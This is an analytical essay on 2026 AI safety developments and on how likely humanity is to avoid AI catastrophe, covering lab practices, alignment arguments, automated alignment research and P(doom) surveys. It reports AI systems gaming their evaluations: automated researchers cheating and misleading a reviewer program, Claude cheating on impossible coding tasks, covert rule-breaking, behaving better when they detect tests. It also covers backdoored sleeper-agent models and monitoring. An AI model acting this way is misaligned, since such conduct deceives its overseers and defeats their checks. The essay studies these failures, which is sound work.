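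OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs, but they have less access than an employee would. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the industry as a whole and suggests that companies hold back to protect their intellectual property. He also asks how Amodei would find out if AI couldn't be built safely.

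No government has required the American companies to do any of this. OpenAI says its agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. Days before the signing, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei thinks voluntary measures are inadequate and that only a law would make every company comply.

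### How much effort goes into safety

The same article reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from making models more capable to work such as security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are to follow. Together with the 150 product engineers who moved earlier, this is a considerable shift. But the figures don't show what share of the company works on safety, because they leave out the people who already did that work and those who didn't change jobs. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, which an AI company would need even if its models had no harmful goals.

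OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Shah's hopes for AI-assisted safety research depend on companies being willing to devote computing power to safety, and evidently OpenAI will devote a good deal to monitoring. But the 20% is relative only to the monitored activity, so if that activity used half of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use a tenth of the total. The estimate also does not measure how much computing power goes to alignment research.

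For the wider industry, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but "not keeping pace" with deployment. The report's definition of "responsible AI" includes privacy and other legal matters, so this conclusion is only loosely about catastrophe.

### How an optimist and a pessimist read the same events

An optimist can point out that the system worked much as the 2019 interviews suggested it would. A visible failure led two fierce competitors to interrupt valuable training, spend heavily on monitoring and give outsiders access. The next failure at OpenAI was smaller, and a monitor detected it. By November, Anthropic was delaying a model without an incident to prompt it. All this happened without the need for a law, while the systems were still too weak to do irreparable damage.

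A pessimist would say that the developers were surprised each time. OpenAI fixed the early July problem, and then the attack happened. It strengthened its defences, and in September a model got past them. Lawsuits and embarrassment may have driven the response as much as fear of extinction did, and these work only when a failure has a victim who can complain. The companies that paused were also the two with the best safety grades. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, the conduct of xAI or DeepSeek matters at least as much, and Anthropic's good behaviour is weak evidence of how either will act.

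Both readings fit the events because the events are mostly evidence about whether developers respond to visible failures, which the two sides don't dispute. Suppose someone initially thinks developers are equally likely to respond to such failures or ignore them. If responsive developers would have paused with a probability of 95% and unresponsive ones with a probability of 20%, seeing the pauses raises her probability that developers are responsive from 50% to about 83%. These numbers are invented, but with almost any reasonable choice the pauses are good evidence that developers respond.

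Now suppose she wants to know whether the developers are removing dangerous motives or only teaching their models to hide them. Developers who are fooling themselves would also pause, install monitors and announce improvements. If the chance of seeing these actions is 95% when the repairs are real and 90% when they are not, seeing them would raise her probability that the repairs are real from 50% to only 51%. A search for hidden misbehaviour by outsiders would give her stronger evidence. If the search has an 80% chance of finding nothing when the repairs are real and a 40% chance when they are not, finding nothing would raise her probability from 51% to about 68%.

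Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, will carry out something close to such a search. According to Mowshowitz, six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

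## Technical evidence on how hard the problem is

Developers can remove a dangerous motive from an AI system only if a method for doing so exists and someone finds it in time. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) grouped views on this into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, developers can largely solve the problem with techniques they already had in 2023, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control or dictate values to a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

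Anthropic didn't pick one of the three scenarios, but it warned that the most pessimistic ones might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. If that is right, a company could watch its models behave better every year and still be heading for disaster, and any experiment on current systems could be misleading in the same way.

### The case that alignment is tractable

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose defended the optimistic end of the range in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, as Steven Byrnes, a more pessimistic researcher, notes in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They argued that parents shape their children's values fairly well without being able to inspect a child's brain or adjust it directly, while AI developers can do both with a neural network. Training calculates how a small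 change to each of the network's billions of numbers would affect its output, then adjusts them all to bring its behaviour closer to what developers want. Pope and Belrose reasoned that if an AI were secretly plotting, the plotting would use parts of the network that could be improving its performance, so training would tend to remove it.

They also argued that models learn human values early, because their training text is full of moral judgements. A more recent essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, makes a similar argument about instructions. Researchers found that models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions about programming and instructions in other languages. This is probably because a model already has the concept of following an instruction before this training, so it needs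 few examples.

Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, seem to be a counterexample, but a comment under Byrnes's post quotes Pope and Belrose as arguing that a jailbreak is one more way for a person to control an AI. That is a fair reply if the worry is an AI with plans of its own, but it doesn't help a developer who is worried about criminals using the model.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* answers the claim about access to the network. Developers have all the network's numbers but are very far from understanding what the numbers do. Researchers can probably work this out eventually, but progress has been slow, and they need to do it before somebody builds a system too powerful to correct.

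*Alignment is proven tractable* credits language models with progress on every part of the alignment problem, above all on getting human values into a machine, but it calls the result "incredibly brittle". It also points out that aligning a model without lasting memory is the easiest possible version of the problem, because the model only has to stay aligned until its context resets. An AI that works for months and remembers everything would be harder to keep aligned.

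### The argument of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the best-known case for pessimism in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same argument in more detail.

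The argument starts from how engineers build modern AI. They design a learning process rather than each part of the system, and that process produces a network that nobody fully understands. It rewards behaviour because developers can observe and score behaviour, but have no comparable way to score a goal. To support this, the book compares training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat that helped them eat well until food companies invented junk food. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used this example to argue that an AI's helpfulness today probably won't carry over to the future. A small difference between what training rewards and what the system pursues might not matter until the system has options it never had in training.

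The next step in the argument is that a system capable of long and difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently. MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish to show that this doesn't require feelings. Stockfish plays to win against every opponent, and if one plan is blocked, it switches to another. An AI that can run a large engineering project despite constant setbacks would need the same persistence. Like the AI that painted cars green, it would treat people's attempts to change its goal as another setback. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so such an AI would probably compete with people for them. Most of the goals it might have are therefore bad for us, even if they include no ill will.

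The last step starts from Shah's concession that methods tested on weak AI systems must keep working once the systems are strong enough to take over. In a passage quoted in Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this transition a gap and insist that the methods must work beyond it "on the first try". A slow takeoff would give researchers more practice, but *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the book's website, says this isn't enough. Researchers could learn a great deal about weak systems and still have to foresee every important difference between them and the first system they can't stop.

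The weakest step in the argument is inferring that bad goals are likely because there are many of them. Training doesn't choose goals at random, just as builders don't arrange bricks at random. Most houses stand up even though nearly all possible arrangements of bricks would be useless as houses. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues similarly that evolution's target partly carried over to a new environment. Contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children, yet most people still want children, and many want their own rather than a stranger's. But birth rates have fallen well below replacement in many rich countries, so this example doesn't give either side much support.

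The essay concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a probability of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%. One commenter objected that "it could go either way" also needs support. Someone who has never thought about the last digit of 139! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139) might give each digit a one-in-ten chance, but the last digit is certainly 0 because one of the numbers multiplied is 10. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found a similarly decisive consideration. The comparison shows that a person may be uncertain only because they haven't seen the argument. But the book's argument depends on analogies with evolution and chess programs, so it can't be as conclusive as the arithmetic.

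### Whether AI systems can align their successors

Optimists expect people to align a superintelligence with AI's help, and the essay describes two scenarios in which AI does most of the work. In one, developers create AI systems as trustworthy as the best people alive, run 10,000 of them at ten times human speed, and ask them to solve the rest of the problem. Together, these systems would do 100,000 years of research work in one year.

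The other story needs much less trust at the start. Developers train AI systems that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a person 12 months. They then ask these systems to build a successor that people can trust with 24-month tasks, and so on, so that no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself. The 12-month systems can check work beyond their individual ability, for example by having many copies each judge a part of it, or by asking the successor to forecast past events whose outcomes only the checkers know.

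A toy model shows what this story depends on. Let m be the share of important instructions that an AI system would violate. Each generation multiplies its predecessor's faults by r and adds some new faults, e:

m in the next generation = r × m + e

If r is 0.5 and e is 1%, a first system that violates 20% of its instructions has successors that violate 11%, then 6.5%, then about 4%, eventually settling at 2%. If r is 1.1 instead, a first system that violates only 1% has a descendant 20 generations later that violates 64%. Whether each generation corrects more faults than it passes on therefore matters more than how good the first system is. Even in the favourable case, later systems still violate 2% of their instructions, which could include the instruction not to take over.

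Yudkowsky and Soares, whom the essay quotes, reject the idea. They think an AI able to solve the problem would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI before the problem is solved. The essay replies that a system trained to follow instructions on one-year research tasks would probably follow them on similar one-year tasks. But a commenter notes that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks. Software can catch some of that cheating automatically, but nobody has an automatic check for whether alignment research is right. The commenter recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to fool human graders by only appearing to hold a ball, and suggests that AI systems could similarly learn to produce alignment plans that look convincing.

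*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops this worry without assuming that any AI is hostile. Automated research could fail because the AI sabotages it, or because nobody finds a solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. It could also contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, so that developers go ahead with an unsafe successor, falsely confident that it is safe. The paper argues that this last danger is real because much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to judge.

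*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful. It proposes starting with experimental work, where results are easier to check, and using that work to improve the methods for checking everything else. It acknowledges that the plan gets harder if the AIs doing the research may be scheming.

### The claim that control is impossible

MIRI expects that a safe design is possible in principle, though not soon or with current methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that the problem is insoluble. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, and that full control is impossible.

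In one argument, Yampolskiy imagines an AI that must carry out every order literally. If it obeys the order "Disobey!", it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys, so no AI can follow every order. He compares literal control with looser kinds using the example of a passenger who tells her self-driving car to stop. A literal car stops in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible car waits for a safe place, and one that understands her well drives to a rest area because she probably needs the toilet. A car that makes all the decisions might take her to the gym for her own good. Yampolskiy concludes that people have to trade control for safety and can't have both in full.

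These arguments rule out perfect obedience, which few people want. A car that ignores one paradoxical order is not dangerous. An impossibility result about all systems also does not rule out carefully designed safe ones. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, yet programmers regularly prove that the particular programs they write will stop. And if success means a good future, giving up some control need not be a failure, since Yudkowsky's ideal Friendly AI would sometimes overrule its programmers. Yampolskiy is right, though, that the lack of a proof of impossibility is no evidence that anyone can build a safe system, so a developer who wants to build a superintelligence should have to show that it will be safe.

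### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can do alignment research. It covered ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the result with the others. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data.

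Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The score on each was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks averages 47%, but its geometric mean is only 33%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero. The evaluation also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

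The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, the trained models also behaved better in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI tries to draw out bad behaviour over a conversation.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the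 best of roughly 150 scored methods and was probably partly luck, since the scores were noisy. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so the agents' ability to make many attempts may be a practical advantage even if their ideas are no better.

These results are evidence that training can change a model's behaviour more than superficially. If the training had only taught the models to pass particular tests, they should have improved little on the unseen benchmark and in the audits. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise. The broader repairs needed several measures that tested for the same fault in different ways. No such measures exist for a fault that nobody has thought of, and Chen and colleagues give this as the first way the method could fail.

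In another experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, a solution using only about 2,400 training examples brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit. The released version, with the full training, scored 72%. The two models were almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on Epoch's capability index, so the experiment barely tests whether a weaker AI can align a stronger one. Sonnet was also trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the 65% is less impressive than the earlier results on unseen tests.

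The monitors found cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and one agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal, for example by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a winning method. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and had to confirm each suspected case, so the 2.4% excludes any kind of cheating that looks harmless to that model.

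Two other studies from Anthropic bear on the plan to hand alignment research to AI systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. The setup imitates people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. Unlike those people, however, the researchers knew the right answers and could see which methods worked. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did, which is a concern for any plan that relies on thousands of AI systems working together.

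### Faults that remain, and tests that models recognise

Chen and colleagues dealt with faults that a benchmark can measure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, argues that when work is hard to check, training often rewards an AI for seeming to have succeeded, so the AI learns to seek apparent success. Training a model's character hasn't overcome this in practice, though developers hoped it would. The essay predicts that the fault will be catastrophic if nobody fixes it before AI becomes far more powerful, but it doesn't claim that current systems are plotting anything.

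Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic told it not to cheat and to report any unreasonable task, but it still cheated 35% of the time. Later models may do better on this test, but OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that keeping a model within its instructions was still a problem in 2026.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train out a more worrying fault, covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from the user. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a set of principles against such actions and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

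That is about a thirtyfold reduction, on evaluations that differed from the training tasks. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. A model misbehaved less when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of a possible test, and more when they removed that awareness. They couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

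An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time. If it recognises 20% of the tests, researchers will measure 8% misbehaviour. If training changes nothing except to raise that share to 95%, they will measure 0.5%, a sixteenfold drop, although the model still misbehaves just as often with real users.

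The researchers could study this only because the models produced written reasoning that people could read. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If this continues, developers will find it harder to tell whether a model behaves better because it has improved or because it has detected that it is being tested.

### What stronger evidence would look like

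Even if a model never recognised a test, good results would not rule out rare failures. If researchers run 10,000 independent tests and see no failure, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A model used a billion times could still fail 300,000 times. That many wrong answers about cooking may be acceptable, but even one attempt to take over could be too many.

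The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real situation, which is impossible for a system that could defeat human oversight. Current models have no real chance of seizing power, so their good conduct doesn't show what they would do if they had that chance. MIRI compares this to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power in real life. An optimist can reply that employers face the same problem whenever they promote someone, and that character usually carries over to the new role, though employers can draw on long experience of people who gained power, which nobody has for a superintelligence.

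Researchers can get better evidence by testing how well people and tools detect hidden goals. One team could deliberately train a secret goal into some models and leave others alone, then ask a second team to identify the altered ones. Anthropic showed that such training is feasible in its "Sleeper Agents" experiments, published in January 2024. The researchers trained models to behave well in ordinary use and badly when a particular signal appeared, and the standard safety training of the time failed to remove the bad behaviour. If the second team found 19 of 20 planted goals and raised one false alarm on 20 unaltered models, then finding nothing in a new model would be good evidence that it had no planted goal. It would be weaker evidence about goals that arise by themselves, which may be harder to find.

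Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains in good behaviour survive long further training on other tasks, which developers routinely do to make models more capable. If a repair to a model's behaviour lasted through repeated rounds of such training without anyone renewing it, that would give some support to Pope and Belrose's view that training can shape a system's goals.

Successful predictions of new models' faults would probably be the most persuasive evidence, because the step to superintelligence also requires extrapolating from earlier models. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster on past generations of AI to predict the next generation's faults from what developers knew about the previous one. If researchers published such forecasts before each new model and were right five times in a row, including about faults that no earlier model had shown, they would have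 some reason to trust a sixth forecast about a model that people couldn't stop. If each new generation kept surprising them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, they would have a good reason not to build that model.

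## Putting a number on the chance of success

No experiment has yet involved an AI that could defeat human oversight, so nobody can measure the baseline chance of success. People estimate it either by dividing the question into smaller ones and combining the answers, or by asking other people what they think. Nearly all published figures are for the chance of catastrophe, so subtracting such a figure from 100% gives the chance of success only in the least demanding sense, which is avoiding catastrophe.

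### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, contains the best-known estimate made by splitting the question into parts. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He considered systems that can make plans, understand what power would get them, and match the best people at tasks like science, business and hacking. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

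| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
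| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Small increases in the premises' probabilities can double their product. If the first five are 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and the last is unchanged, the product is 10.4%. Someone who now considers the first two premises settled and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers also gets about 10%.

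The list is probably more useful for locating disagreements than for its final figure. A pessimist might put the chance that safe systems are far harder to build at 95% instead of Carlsmith's 40%, and the chance that a power-seeking AI would win at 90% instead of his 40%. Her final figure is 27%, and she knows which two premises to discuss with him.

### Required steps and alternative routes

The form of a list can affect the answer more than the numbers in it. Suppose success requires six steps. Developers must recognise the danger, find a remedy, find it in time and use it, their competitors must use it too, and it must keep working on stronger systems. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of success is:

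0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

Now suppose there are five routes to success, and any one of them is enough, as with Christiano's several ways out. Alignment may turn out to be easy, people may solve it through a large research effort, AI systems may solve it for them, governments may agree to stop, or well-behaved AI systems may contain the dangerous ones. If each route has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one works is:

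1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

None of these numbers sounds extreme, and the same person might accept any of them, depending on which list she saw first. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of steps towards catastrophe, which lowers P(doom). Doing the same with steps towards success lowers the chance of success instead. There can be good reasons to list steps towards success. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the permanent loss of any one of three things as a catastrophe: human existence, sufficient civilisational capacity, and people's meaningful control over their lives. If each has an independent 95% chance of lasting, the chance of keeping all three is 86%.

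Yudkowsky calls the misuse of long lists of stages the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver estimated Trump's chance at about 2% by giving him a 50% chance at each stage, but Trump won the nomination. A single upset can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but Silver later admitted that it was a guess, not the output of a statistical model.

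Yudkowsky thinks such lists go wrong in several ways. People hesitate to give any step a probability as high as 98%, so each step lowers the total too much. They forget other routes to the same result. They also don't fully account for the earlier steps having already happened when they estimate the later ones. For example, a candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than he looked at the start, so his estimated chance at the sixth should be higher.

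Carlsmith estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, so he didn't treat them as independent. The criticism is that people estimate such conditional probabilities badly. But routes are seldom independent either, and assuming they are makes the answer too high. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each of the six steps has a 98% chance if it is easy and 62% if it is hard, which still averages 80%. Each of the five routes has a 55% chance if it is easy and 5% if it is hard, which still averages 30%. The six steps now give a 47% chance of success instead of 26%, and the five routes give 60% instead of 83%. Accounting for this shared cause reduces the gap between the two answers from 57 percentage points to 13. Anyone who estimates the chance of success by breaking it into parts should therefore try both kinds of list and, if the answers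 are far apart, look for what the items have in common.

### What AI researchers answer

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed AI researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before, offering $50 for a response. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The median estimate of the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance.

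AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the same question was 18.3% and the median 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

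The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean barely moved. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 5% or less falls from 51% to 49%. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers became much more worried.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In the 2024 survey, researchers put an even chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2098, although the two events sound almost the same. In 2022, researchers gave a median of 10% to extinction or disempowerment because people fail to control AI, while others gave only 5% to the same outcome from AI for any reason, even though the broader event can't be less likely. This may be because different people answered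 the two questions, but it is still a reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

People also tend to change the wording when they repeat the result. Aaron Scher of MIRI, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), summarised the median view as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The question covered permanent disempowerment as well, and didn't assume that people keep building AI.

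Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticizes the survey itself, arguing that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that half of the respondents in 2023 were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. The invitation also hid the topic, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it, so people who disliked the questions can't have skewed the results much by quitting.

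The people who never started the survey are a bigger problem. Grace compared their available demographic details with those of respondents, but researchers of the same age and nationality can disagree completely about AI. Suppose that only 20% of the people who ignored the 2024 survey would have given catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone invited would then be about 23%, not 51%. Nobody has shown that nonrespondents are so much less worried, and they could be more worried. The survey also probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts used.

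In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about surveillance or fraud.

"Catastrophe" can also mean something much milder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning. The study counted any outcome with at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years if business continues as usual. Covid-19 killed several million people without coming close to ending civilisation, so these answers are weak evidence about P(doom).

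Two smaller polls from 2026 used definitions closer to extinction. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and some thought too little is known to estimate it. In October, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

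### Specialists, superforecasters and track records

Being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. So the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought specialists together with superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and could revise them. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

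In a forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. News reports sometimes give only one group's estimate. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites only the 3%, as if it were the whole tournament's forecast.

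Both groups underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the median specialist expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is also substantially underestimating progress.

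The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress don't establish that they are also nearer the truth about extinction. A forecaster who expects slow progress will see less danger before 2100, but somebody could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about what AI systems will do with their abilities. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their long-term fears. AI Impacts knows of no group with demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

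Waiting to see what happens almost certainly won't settle the matter either. If you start out evenly split between the forecasts of 3% and 0.38%, and humanity survives the century, your confidence in the 3% should fall only from 50% to 49.3%, because survival was very likely under both. Evidence from near misses or better theories could distinguish between them.

Panels can also produce numbers that look like probabilities of an event but aren't. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23% if every member were sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", even if none of them thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected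 its description after criticism.

### Individual estimates

Many people in the field have stated a personal P(doom). The figures below are for different events, so their order is only rough.

| Person | Stated chance of catastrophe | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | up to 99.999999% | as low as 1 in 100 million |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | below 1 in 20 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70–80% | 20–30% |
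| Paul Christiano, in 2023 | 46%, irreversible damage within ten years of powerful AI | 54% |
| Dario Amodei | 25%, things going "really, really badly" | 75% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | 90% |
| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta | below 0.01% | above 99.99% |

The warnings of September 2026 added more numbers, with conditions that differ even more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which has only a few years left. Hubinger was giving a personal opinion and added that the risk from current models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares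 his figure with two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Christiano didn't give a number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

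People who volunteer such figures aren't a random sample. Irving's appeared in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. So did one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. People join safety teams partly because they are worried. That is a reason to give less weight to how many of them agree, but not to ignore their arguments, since they know the evidence unusually well.

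Many of the figures also depend on one another. In 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10 to 20% after considering what others think. Deferring is sensible for one person, since others may have noticed something he missed, but it can mislead an outsider who counts the resulting estimates as separate opinions. Suppose one researcher privately believes 50% and three believe 10%. If they all defer to the group's average, all four will say 20%, and a newspaper could report a consensus on a number that none of them had reached independently.

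*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer matches that of the researchers in the 2024 survey, but the models were probably trained on published polls, so their answers add almost nothing to the evidence.

### What a one-in-a-million baseline would mean

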